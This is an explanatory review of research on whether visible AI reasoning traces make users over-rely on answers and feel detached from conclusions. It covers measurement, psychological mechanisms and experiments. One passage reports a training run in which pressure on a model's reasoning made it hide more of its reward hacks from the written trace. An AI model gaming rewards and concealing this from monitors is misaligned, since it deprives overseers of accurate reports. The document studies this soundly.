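# Over-reliance on AI-generated reasoning and people's detachment from its conclusions

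## What the question is and how it is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text before it gives its final answer. The model can use this text to restate the problem, try an approach, check a result and change course. Most leading AI systems now work this way, and many can show users some version of the intermediate text. Someone who asks about a tax rule or a bug in a program may therefore get an argument as well as a conclusion.

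That could be good for the person asking, because they can check the steps they see. It could also be bad, because they may see a page of orderly working and assume there is nothing left to check. The question is whether people who see an AI's reasoning think less about the problem, understand the answer less well, and feel less ownership of the conclusion.

### What users actually see

A reasoning trace is the text a model produces on the way to its answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a mid-2026 guide for software developers, puts its length at anywhere from a few hundred tokens (word fragments) to tens of thousands. Even a school exercise, solving x² + 4x + 4 = 0, takes 886 tokens of reasoning out of 1,525 in total in an example from Google's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for Gemini models.

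Few people read the trace itself. They usually see a reasoning summary, which is a shortened account of the trace, or an after-the-fact explanation. The latter is a justification that a model writes once the answer already exists, as when someone asks a chatbot "why?", and it can come from a different model than the one that answered. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared people's responses to all of these in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. For the after-the-fact explanations, they had one DeepSeek model argue for answers that another had produced. "Visible reasoning" means any trace, summary or after-the-fact explanation that a user can see.

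OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withhold the raw reasoning traces of their main commercial models. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide as of late November 2026, no setting returns the raw text. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return no reasoning text by default. This applies to the programming interface on which other companies build products, and Anthropic's own apps can differ. OpenAI gives developers summaries only on request. Google also supplies summaries on request, and Agent Studio, its workbench for developers, puts them in a "Thoughts" panel that the user has to expand.

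ChatGPT matters more than any of these for ordinary users. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers against showing raw traces to the public and says that OpenAI itself uses a summarizer model to condense the trace and block harmful content. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the summary typically appeared in a drop-down that users could open or ignore. Users of GPT-6 choose how much the model thinks, and according to OpenAI's November 2026 help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a response may now begin while the thinking continues.

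Raw traces come mostly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. So an experiment that shows people raw traces tests something that most users of the big commercial products never see. An experiment that shows everyone a summary is closer to ordinary use, but a ChatGPT user might never have opened that summary.

### What a trace is for, and what it can leave out

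Developers introduced reasoning traces to get better answers out of models. Anthropic gives the standard rationale, which is that a model answering in a single pass has to get everything right at the first attempt, with no scratch work and no chance to change its approach. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) point out in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* that using the same text to explain the answer to people came later. The original purpose does not require a trace to teach anyone anything or to be complete, so a trace can improve the answer and still omit the consideration that settled it.

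Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, re-examines a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The researchers looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Over the run, features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visibility into the model's thoughts, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

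These figures come from a training run with a known flaw, so they don't estimate how often a commercial model's reasoning leaves things out. But by the end of that run, even a careful reader who checked every trace for admitted shortcuts would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts taken.

A summary puts the reader one step further than the trace does from how the model reached its answer. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, and perhaps they usually do, but the reader has no trace to compare them with. An example in OpenAI's guide unintentionally shows a mismatch between a summary and an answer. When the model is asked for the capital of France, the summary of its reasoning mentions that it might be nice to add a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is a single plain sentence that only names the city. An after-the-fact explanation puts the reader even further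 away, because it played no part in producing the answer.

None of this establishes how visible reasoning affects the person reading it. Readers could become complacent even with a perfectly faithful trace, and they could learn from a sound argument in an unfaithful one. Fernandes and colleagues explicitly separate a trace's faithfulness from its effect on readers, and study traces only as text that users respond to. Still, the gap between trace and answer limits how much even a diligent reader can find out by reading the trace.

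### Reliance, agreement and trust

Reliance means accepting an AI's answer or acting on it. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and its natural measure is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

Trust, as researchers usually measure it, is different from reliance. They ask people to rate how far they trust the system, but people can report high trust and still check everything, or complain about AI and paste in whatever it gives them. Agreement, the share of all answers that a person accepts, is closer to behaviour but doesn't account for whether the person should have accepted them. A new display that makes people agree with an AI more often could therefore improve or worsen their decisions, depending on which additional answers they accept.

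Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user sees each answer and decides whether to accept it. The user accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones when the AI's reasoning is hidden, and 76 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones when it is shown.

| | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
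| Agreement (answers accepted, of 100) | 80 | 91 |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 80 | 81 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong answers accepted) | 50% | 75% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 12.5% | 16.5% |

A correct judgement is either accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, so the user made 70 + 10 = 80 correct judgements without visible reasoning and 76 + 5 = 81 with it. Visible reasoning helped slightly on that measure, but over-reliance rose from 50% to 75%. The user became more willing to accept any answer, which raised the total because most of the AI's answers were right. The user did not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 37.5 percentage points (87.5% against 50%) to 20 (95% against 75%).

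The total depends heavily on how often the AI errs. At the same acceptance rates, showing the reasoning adds about six correct judgements if the AI is right on 95 questions, but removes about nine if it is right on only 50. Researchers often make the AI much worse than a current product would be on ordinary questions, because over-reliance can hardly be measured when almost no answers are wrong. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, and Fernandes and colleagues chose ten problems on which the models scored five. An overall accuracy figure from such a study does not apply to a system that is usually right. The separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers apply better, though not perfectly, as people may adjust to how often they notice the AI making mistakes.

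The last row of the table shows what Palod and colleagues call "false trust", the share of the answers a person accepted that were wrong. This differs from over-reliance, which is the share of all the wrong answers that the person accepted, and the two can move in opposite directions. If the user with visible reasoning had accepted all 80 right answers and 11 of the wrong ones, over-reliance would have risen from 50% to 55% while false trust fell from 12.5% to about 12.1%.

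Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Fernandes and colleagues separate two parts of it. Metacognitive accuracy is how close a person's estimate of their own performance is to their actual performance. A user who made 81 correct judgements but believes they made 95 has overestimated by 14. Metacognitive sensitivity is whether people are more confident in their correct judgements than in their incorrect ones. Fernandes and colleagues measured this by having participants move a slider after each problem to show how sure they were. A user who was right 81% of the time and set the slider to 81% after every problem would have the average right but no sensitivity, so their ratings would not help them decide which answers to double-check.

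### Detachment

Over-reliance concerns whether people accept wrong conclusions, while detachment concerns how they hold any conclusion they accept, even a true one. A person is detached from a conclusion if they hold it without having weighed the reasons for it (a loss of engagement), without being able to restate those reasons (a loss of understanding), or without feeling that the conclusion is their own (a loss of ownership). These losses can occur separately.

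People who follow an AI's advice on whether to fix their mortgage rate can differ in how much effort they put into the reasoning, how well they understand it, and whether they see the conclusion as their own. A banker may accept the advice at a glance and still be able to give the full argument for it. A first-time buyer may spend an hour on the reasoning and be unable to explain it afterward. Another buyer might check every figure, follow every step, and still think of the conclusion as "what the AI told me to do". Someone who did none of this may, a month later, sincerely remember having worked it out alone.

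Engagement is the mental work of forming a view on a problem, checking steps, and persisting when it gets hard. Researchers usually infer it from behaviour, such as time spent, whether people commit to their own answer before looking at the AI's, and how often they check or change its output. They also ask about effort, often with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task felt. Time spent is an unreliable measure because a long trace takes a while to read, and people may not be thinking the whole time they are reading. Less engagement is not always a fault. People use calculators, for example, for cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task requires.

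Understanding has to be tested because people can feel they understand something when they don't. In the usual tests, people restate the grounds for the answer or solve a related problem once they no longer have the AI. Lim and colleagues use more fine-grained tests. They ask readers which step an answer depends on, where the reasoning changes direction and which steps support which others, and they check whether readers can find an error in a trace and say what kind it is. These tests measure whether a person can follow the reasoning on the page, which is a weaker form of understanding than being able to produce it the next day.

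Ownership is a feeling, so researchers mostly measure it by asking people to rate how strongly they agree that a text, idea or decision is their own. Some also test whether people remember who contributed what. The two measures can give different results because, as Fernandes and colleagues note from earlier psychology, people often credit themselves with information that came from outside. A high ownership score therefore doesn't prove that a person did the work, since they may have forgotten who did.

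### The comparison that answers the question

To measure how seeing an AI's reasoning affects people, researchers need to give everyone the same question and the same AI answer, and randomly choose who also sees the reasoning. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, seeing the reasoning caused the difference. Some of the AI's answers must be wrong, or researchers cannot detect over-reliance.

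It is hard to vary the reasoning people see while keeping the answer the same, because different ways of prompting a model for reasoning tend to change its answers as well. Lim and colleagues wanted problems on which six formats of reasoning all led to the correct answer, and only 27 of their 140 candidates qualified. Commercial secrecy adds another difficulty. Fernandes and colleagues used GPT-5 both for participants who saw only the answer and for those who saw a summary of the reasoning, so those two groups can be compared directly. But GPT-5's full trace is not available, so for participants who saw a full trace they used gpt-oss-20b instead, and they also put the final answer behind a button. They chose problems on which the two models scored equally, which reduces the problem, but a difference between that group and the others could still come from the model's style or from the button.

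A better test keeps the model's reasoning on and varies only whether people see it, because turning the reasoning off would also make the model's answers to hard problems worse. Anthropic's API lets researchers vary the display alone, since the model reasons in the same way whether the developer asks for a summary of the reasoning or an empty field.

Much of the research cited on this subject compares people who have an AI with people who do not. These studies are often good, and they bear on whether AI help in general weakens thinking. But the group with the AI gets the answer as well as any reasoning that comes with it, and getting the answer may be what causes the harm. Suppose students who used an AI with visible reasoning score 10 points lower on a later test than students who worked alone. The answers might have lowered their scores by 6 points and the reasoning by another 4, or the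 answers might have lowered them by 15 and the reasoning raised them by 5. Only a comparison with a third group, given the answers without the reasoning, could show which happened. The practical advice would be to hide the reasoning in the first case and show it in the second.

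## Why visible reasoning might make people think less

Someone who already has the answer has little reason to keep working on a problem. Showing them the reasoning as well could make them think even less, although it gives them something to check. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have proposed several mechanisms that could have this effect. Most of these ideas are older than reasoning models, and more than one can operate in the same person at once.

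The right remedy depends on which mechanism is at work. Paying people to be careful should help if they skip checks to save effort, but much less if they believe they already understand the argument.

### Handing over the work

In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), Risko and Gilbert use the term broadly enough to cover both tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. They treat the choice to offload as metacognitive, meaning it depends on how well people think they would manage unaided.

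Asking a chatbot a question is offloading in this sense, and visible reasoning lets people offload more. Someone who gets only an answer and wants to know why it is right has to build the argument themselves, whereas a reasoning trace supplies it. People who don't build the argument themselves get less practice and later remember less of it.

If offloading is the only reason people think less, they should have a weaker grasp of only the steps they hand over. Someone who decides which costs matter in a mortgage comparison and leaves the arithmetic to the AI should later be able to defend the choice of costs but be hazy about the sums. People who doubt their own arithmetic should hand over more of it, even when the AI's output is the same. Offloading does not imply that anyone accepts wrong answers, since a shopper can let a calculator do the adding and still notice that the total is absurd.

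Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) observe that people usually welcome the lighter mental load and greater reliability that offloading brings, but often worry about what it does to their minds. They cite Nicholas Carr's 2008 article "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" as the classic expression of that worry. The concept of offloading is too broad to settle whether the worry is justified, since it covers both a shopping list and a ghostwritten essay.

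### Whether a check is worth making

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people choose, though not necessarily consciously, to over-rely on an AI. They weigh the effort of solving the task themselves or checking the AI's answer against accepting that answer, which takes no effort. People rarely use an automatic reply for an important email to their boss, for instance, because a mistake there would have serious consequences.

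A simple formula captures the comparison. Checking an answer pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

where p is the AI's accuracy, d is the chance that a check catches an error, L is the loss from an error, and c is the cost of checking in the same units as L. The left side is what a check saves on average.

Suppose d = 0.5, L = 100 and c = 3. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a check saves 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 on average, which is more than c. If the AI is right 98% of the time, a check saves only 1, which is less than c. The break-even accuracy is 94%, so a sensible person who was no lazier than before would stop checking once models became more accurate than that.

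Visible reasoning can shift this calculation in either direction. A readable trace might reduce the effort of checking from 3 to 0.5, because following a worked argument is easier than building one. Checking would then be worthwhile even at 98% accuracy, since it would save 1 on average and take 0.5. But the trace might also make the AI look more reliable. If a page of orderly working raises a user's estimate of the AI's accuracy from 90% to 95%, the saving they expect from a check falls from 5 to 2.5. That is less than the original effort of 3, so the user stops checking, although the AI is no more accurate than before.

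If a trace both raises belief and makes errors easier to find, checking is still worthwhile, because the expected benefit of 2.5 exceeds the effort of 0.5. The harm in this example comes from traces that impress people without making errors easier to find. A trace could also reduce d, the chance of catching an error, by making a convincing case for a wrong answer or by omitting the consideration that settled it. With belief at 95% and the effort of checking at 0.5, checking is no longer worthwhile once d drops below 10%.

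People don't work through this formula when they use an AI, and it leaves out the risk that checking leads someone to reject a right answer. But unlike the other accounts, this one predicts that raising the stakes or making checks easier would reduce over-reliance, even among people whose trust in the AI hasn't changed.

### Mazes and biographies

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, before reasoning models were in general use. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could catch the mistake.

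The drawn route made no clear difference to over-reliance on mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, but reduced it on mazes of 50 × 50. The cost-benefit account implies this, because a drawn route saves much more work in a maze that takes minutes to solve than in one people can solve at a glance.

The researchers then made the explanation harder to use. They replaced the drawn route with written directions beside the maze, such as "left, left, up, right". The directions contained the same information, but people had to trace each step onto the maze. Over-reliance was higher with written directions than with the drawn route, and the directions did no better than giving no explanation. The researchers also made an easier version, which coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw that version accepted none of the AI's wrong suggestions.

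Over-reliance also fell when the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the last experiment, participants could take a lower reward in exchange for seeing the AI's route. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a route through a medium maze than through an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions.

These results are good evidence that people don't over-rely on AI at some fixed rate, but they are less encouraging about reasoning traces than they first appear. The mazes gave explanations the best possible chance, because every error crossed a wall and every explanation exposed it. A model's mistaken argument about a tax rule contains no error that obvious. The written directions, which Vasconcelos and colleagues liken to a logical argument in prose, didn't reduce over-reliance. They didn't increase it either, so people did not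 treat the mere presence of an explanation as a reason to agree.

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) got what looks like the opposite result. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. The AI was a statistical classifier that worked from the words in the text and was far simpler than a language model. About half the participants saw only its answer, and the rest also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against it.

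Zhang and colleagues analyzed 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, measuring the difficulty of each by how much people disagreed about it when they had no AI. On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights were less likely to accept the AI's mistake. This benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights accepted the mistake slightly more often, if anything. The evidence is modest, because the change with difficulty was statistically significant for acceptance of the AI's wrong answer (p = 0.039) but not for whether people found the right one (p = 0.118).

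Explanations helped on hard mazes and on easy biographies. These findings are compatible because "hard" meant different things in the two tasks. A bigger maze takes longer to solve, but it has one clear solution, which a drawn line makes quick to verify. A harder biography takes no longer to read but fits several professions, and someone who can't tell whether it describes a surgeon or a physician has nothing to compare the highlighted words with. In terms of the formula, a bigger maze increases the effort of checking, and the drawn route reduces it. An ambiguous biography lowers the chance that a check will catch the error, and highlights do little to change that.

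If this is right, visible reasoning should help most when the work is long but the reader can tell whether each step is right, as in long arithmetic. It should help least when the reader couldn't judge a step even with unlimited time, as when a layperson reads an argument for one of two plausible diagnoses. Neither experiment showed anyone a model's written argument, so we can't estimate from them how large these effects are with current systems.

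Zhang and colleagues also asked participants afterwards how much they had thought about the AI's suggestions. The answers did not vary detectably with difficulty or with the highlights. If people are weighing the effort of thinking against its benefits, they may not be able to report it.

### Easy reading and the feeling of understanding

Other explanations start from processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognitive Agency Surrender* that readers mistake smooth, well-organised text for accurate text. They add that a coherent rationale satisfies the need for cognitive closure, the wish for a definite answer, so the reader stops looking for problems. A rationale meant to encourage scrutiny would then end it early. Xu and colleagues state this with great confidence, but their article argues for the mechanism without testing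 it.

Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, describes a related mistake in which people experience the clarity of an AI's answer as their own clarity. He models perceived and actual knowledge separately. Leaving out a few terms, the equations are:

- perceived knowledge next = perceived knowledge now + a × fluency − b × gaps discovered
- actual knowledge next = actual knowledge now + g × effortful recall or self-explanation − h × offloading

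Fluency appears only in the first equation and effort only in the second, so a person who reads one clear explanation after another can feel steadily better informed while learning very little. The model is conceptual and Adhikari has not estimated its constants, but he draws a testable prediction from it. Fluent explanations should raise people's sense of understanding more than their recall or their ability to apply the idea elsewhere, especially if nobody asks them to put it in their own words.

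In the cost-benefit account, people know they haven't checked the AI's reasoning, whereas people misled by its fluency think there is nothing left to check. A bonus for accuracy should have little effect on the latter, but if asked to explain the argument without looking at it, they should be surprised by how poorly they do. Fluency can also have this effect when the AI is right, producing detachment without over-reliance.

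If ease of reading drives the effect, the format of the reasoning should also matter. Raw traces often contain false starts and abandoned approaches, which a summary leaves out. A summary should therefore give people more unearned confidence than a raw trace of the same reasoning.

### Length as a sign of quality

A cruder possibility is that people take the length of visible reasoning as a sign of its strength. Two theories of persuasion from the 1980s, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model and Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, hold that people examine arguments closely only when they have the motivation and the ability. Otherwise they rely on surface cues, such as the speaker's expertise or the number and length of the arguments.

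A reasoning trace works well as a surface cue because it is often long and looks like hard work, and people can see both without reading it. The long working that a Gemini model produced for a school equation might reassure a user who read only the first line.

If people use the length of a reasoning trace as a cue for whether to accept its answer, padding the trace with steps that add nothing should make them accept the answer more often. Fluency predicts the opposite, because longer text is usually more tiring to read. The effect of length should be strongest among people who skim, and it should vanish or reverse among those who read closely enough to notice the padding. Researchers who compared brief and long reasoning have found the two about equally persuasive, which counts against a strong version of the length explanation.

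### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency for later judgements to stay close to a first figure or suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues list it among the reasons others had proposed for why showing people an AI's explanations often failed to reduce over-reliance. A person who sees the AI's answer starts from it and adjusts too little, and the explanation gives them reasons to keep it.

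The distinctive prediction is that people who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's should be swayed less by it, even if the AI's text, the stakes and the effort of checking are the same. Order could also make two kinds of visible reasoning affect people differently. People read an after-the-fact explanation when they already know the AI's answer, whereas a reasoning trace shown before the answer might give them a chance to form their own view, unless it states the likely answer in its opening lines, as traces often do.

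Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for information oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s. The bias can lead to errors of commission, such as a pilot shutting down a healthy engine because a faulty system recommends it, and errors of omission, such as a pilot missing a fault because the system gave no warning.

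Errors of omission are the more interesting possibility for reasoning traces. If a trace shows the model checking its units and signs, readers may focus on those and overlook whatever the trace doesn't mention. If so, visible reasoning should make people better at catching the errors it draws attention to and worse at catching the rest. Automation bias also implies that people should follow the same text more readily when they think a machine wrote it than when they think a person did. Neither fluency nor length would explain that difference.

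Zhang and colleagues' results on their easiest biographies provide a little support for one or other of these biases. The AI's wrong suggestions misled some people even on these, which surprised the researchers. Checking an easy biography takes almost no effort, so a simple cost-benefit account doesn't seem to explain the result well. However, a correct answer earned participants only a penny, and they may have felt that even a quick check wasn't worth it. The maze experiments favor the cost-benefit account, since it is hard to see why anchoring alone would weaken when the bonus goes up.

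### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) propose Tri-System Theory. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning that an AI performs outside the brain.

The theory describes several routes from a question to an answer. Suppose someone wonders whether to repay a loan early. In cognitive offloading, they form a view, ask an AI to work out the interest, and fit the result into their own thinking. In cognitive surrender, they glance at the question, ask the AI, and adopt its answer as their own without checking it. On the "autopilot" route, they pass the question straight to the AI and take its answer without any thought.

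Shaw and Nave argue that people surrender to AI because its fluent, confident output seems authoritative. People normally start to deliberate when they sense conflict or uncertainty. Authoritative output weakens that signal, so they skip deliberation without deciding to. The theory implies that people who surrender will rarely override the AI, will give shorter justifications, and will feel confident even when they are wrong. They may also mistake the AI's reasoning for their own.

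In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted a chatbot mostly adopted its answer even when it was wrong, and bonuses combined with feedback reduced this without eliminating it. But the chatbot always gave a short rationale with its answer, so the experiments don't show what the rationale contributed. Shaw and Nave's theory is consistent with an effect in either direction, because they say that fluent output encourages surrender but also suggest that transparent explanations could prompt people to think.

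### The case for deferring

Accepting a conclusion without examining it is often sensible, though all of these accounts treat it as a loss. Most of what anyone knows comes from other people, and nobody has time to verify it all. *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis without understanding the reasoning is doing what Shaw and Nave call surrender. Philosophers call this epistemic deference.

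The argument gets stronger as AI improves. If an AI gets 98% of some kind of question right and a user working alone gets 80%, a user who works out every answer themselves and goes with it will do far more work and lose 18 percentage points of accuracy. Checking the AI's answers helps only if the user corrects more wrong answers than they spoil right ones, which is hard when only 1 answer in 50 is wrong. Shaw and Nave accept much of this, writing that surrender is not inherently irrational and may even be optimal where the system is statistically superior.

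The extended mind thesis challenges the assumption that the AI's reasoning is someone else's. Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced it in 1998 with the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto looks up an address, the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, and Clark and Chalmers conclude that it is literally part of his mind. Under their parity principle, a process that we would call thinking if it happened in the head also counts as thinking when an outside resource does it. According to *Enacting Media*, the main conditions are that the resource is reliable, trustworthy and accessible.

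An AI model doesn't work much like a brain, but later versions of the extended-mind thesis don't require it to. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Clark, who emphasise hybrid processes in which the inner and outer parts are very different but closely integrated. Clark has since applied the extended-mind view to generative AI. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) similarly argue that outside supports such as writing and arithmetic notation have always been part of human intelligence. They see the danger in "unstructured delegation", where people hand over evaluation as well as calculation without any practice for maintaining their own judgement.

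If the extended mind thesis is right, much of the worry about detachment is mistaken. A conclusion that someone reaches with an AI can be as much theirs as a sum they do on paper. Testing them without the AI would be like hiding Otto's notebook and concluding that he has a poor memory. This seriously challenges any study that treats unaided performance as the true measure of a person's thinking.

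The comparison with Otto has limits. He wrote the entries himself and accepted them at the time, whereas a user has never seen an AI's argument about a new question before reading it. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues add that notebooks and calculators are passive, while companies shape an AI's output to serve their own objectives. They accept that AI can become part of a person's mind and find this more worrying than surrender, because people can't easily resist an influence they experience as their own thinking. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) proposes a category called "midtended" cognition, between what a person intends and what an outside process contributes.

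The extended-mind reply is therefore most convincing for a person who uses an AI regularly, steers it, and knows roughly where it fails. It is much less convincing for someone who glances at a reasoning trace and accepts the conclusion. Even if a person and an AI form one thinking system, it still matters whether that system catches its errors.

### Telling surrender from justified deference

A single accepted answer can't show whether someone surrendered or deferred for good reason, because the difference is in how they would have acted in other circumstances. Someone who defers for good reason has some evidence that the source is more accurate than they are on this kind of question, and would look more closely if the stakes rose, something seemed odd, or checking became easy. Someone who has surrendered would accept the answer in all of these cases.

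Researchers could test this by varying the quantities in the formula (the AI's accuracy, the loss from an error and the effort of checking) and seeing whether people check more when it is more worthwhile. By this standard, the people solving mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study were not surrendering, since they accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes when more money was at stake.

Shaw and Nave use a simpler rule for cases where someone consults the AI and it is wrong. They count following the AI as surrender and correcting it as offloading. But this rule would count a careful reader fooled by a clever rationale as surrendering, and someone who rejected the answer on a lucky hunch as offloading. It measures over-reliance well enough, but not how much scrutiny people applied.

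Deferring to an AI is also usually harder to justify than deferring to a doctor. Patients know that doctors have qualifications and answer for their mistakes. An AI user may know that the system is usually right, but have little idea how often it is right about, say, the tax treatment of a foreign pension. Visible reasoning might help users judge this if it showed where the model was unsure. But it might also hide how little they know about the model's reliability if it looked equally confident whether the model was right or wrong.

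Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues think Tri-System Theory adds little to the concept of automation bias. They expect that Shaw and Nave's results would recur if a confident human adviser gave the same answers. They also see a contradiction in calling the AI a system of the mind when the theory says people surrender to something outside themselves. They are defending a rival theory, "System 0", in which AI filters information before a person starts thinking. Their prediction about human advisers is untested, and it is in tension with evidence they cite in the same paper. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025) found that biased AI systems amplified people's biases more than other people did.

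The objection to calling an AI "System 3" seems right, but the name matters little. The idea of surrender is more useful, because automation bias concerns errors, whereas someone can also surrender to a right answer and end up with a true belief they never examined. Shaw and Nave also claim that people may take the AI's reasoning for their own, which automation bias does not imply. To show that surrender differs from ordinary deference, researchers would need to find that people who accept an AI's argument unchecked later claim it as their own more often than people who accept the same argument from a human adviser.

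## Experiments that show or hide the model's reasoning

The proposed mechanisms don't establish whether seeing a model's reasoning makes people more careless or more careful. The most direct evidence comes from four experiments in which everyone could get an AI's answer, but only some people also saw reasoning for it. A fifth, much smaller study compared the judgements people made when they had a model's reasoning with those they made without AI help.

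The four experiments differed in what they presented as reasoning. Two included raw reasoning traces, one used reasoning that a model had rewritten, and one used after-the-fact explanations. A polished case for an answer may affect readers differently from a trace full of doubts and restarts, so the results don't all apply to the same products.

### Hiring decisions when people know more than the AI

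In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people played hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then predicted whether each new candidate should get the job. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the same ten decisions.

For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same information. For the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which stood for what an interviewer learns by meeting someone. The researchers told them that the AI lacked this score. In the formula that determined the correct decisions, the personality score carried more weight than either of the other two scores. The researchers set the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the personality score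 and less accurate than people with it.

Participants made a decision about each candidate before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their minds. Each correct decision earned them 7.5 cents, but they got no feedback during the task. One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" and then the recommendation. A second group also saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw that paragraph and two more.

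| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, last 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the personality score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Visible reasoning raised agreement with the AI by at most 2 points when the AI had as much information as the participants. The increase was at least twice as large when participants had a good reason to overrule the AI, but it still amounted to less than one extra agreement per person across 20 candidates. All three groups used the personality score well, but the groups that saw reasoning gained less accuracy from it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to rely less on their own knowledge.

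A smaller gain doesn't prove that, because the gain is accuracy on the last 20 candidates minus accuracy on the first 20, and it also shrinks if visible reasoning made people more accurate at the start. Chen and colleagues report that it did, modestly. For the person making the decision, the important question is whether accuracy on the last 20 candidates was lower with the reasoning than without it.

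Every decision was either to hire or to reject, so agreeing with the AI about one more candidate makes at most one more decision right. Extensive reasoning raised agreement on the first 20 candidates by 2.0 points, so it should have raised accuracy on them by no more than 2.0 points. But the gain in accuracy from the first 20 candidates to the last 20 was 3.2 points smaller than in the group without reasoning. Accuracy on the last 20 must therefore have been at least 1.2 points lower than in that group, and it could have been up to 3.2 points lower. The same calculation for brief reasoning gives a range of 0.7 to 2.0 points.

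These ranges don't account for chance. They also assume that reasoning did not lead people to reject more of the AI's wrong recommendations early on. If it did, accuracy could have risen by more than agreement did. Final accuracy probably fell, but the loss was small, at about 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points for extensive reasoning.

Gemini's own reasoning was too long to show, so the researchers had a model rewrite it. For the long version, they asked for a narrative that gave three reasons for the decision and sounded as if the writer was still working things out. For the short version, they ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Participants therefore read a one-sided case for the decision.

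In one of the paper's examples, the ten past decisions include two candidates with identical scores for education and experience, only one of whom got the job. Nothing in the information given to the AI explained the difference, which was a good reason for uncertainty. Yet both versions of the reasoning make a confident case for rejecting a new candidate, and neither mentions the pair. Chen and colleagues had suggested that signs of doubt in a model's reasoning might help people judge its accuracy. Their rewriting left little room for such signs, so their result applies better to polished summaries than to raw traces.

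Participants also could not tell the AI about the personality score. In an ordinary chat, a user who notices that the AI is missing a fact can type it in and ask again. The experiment is closer to using a workplace tool that gives a recommendation but doesn't let users ask questions.

All participants had to commit to a decision before seeing the AI's, which should have limited anchoring. The AI's reasoning still had an effect. That effect might have been larger if participants hadn't decided first, but Chen and colleagues had no group that skipped this step.

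### Explanations for true and false answers

Agreement rates like these combine right and wrong recommendations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured agreement with each separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

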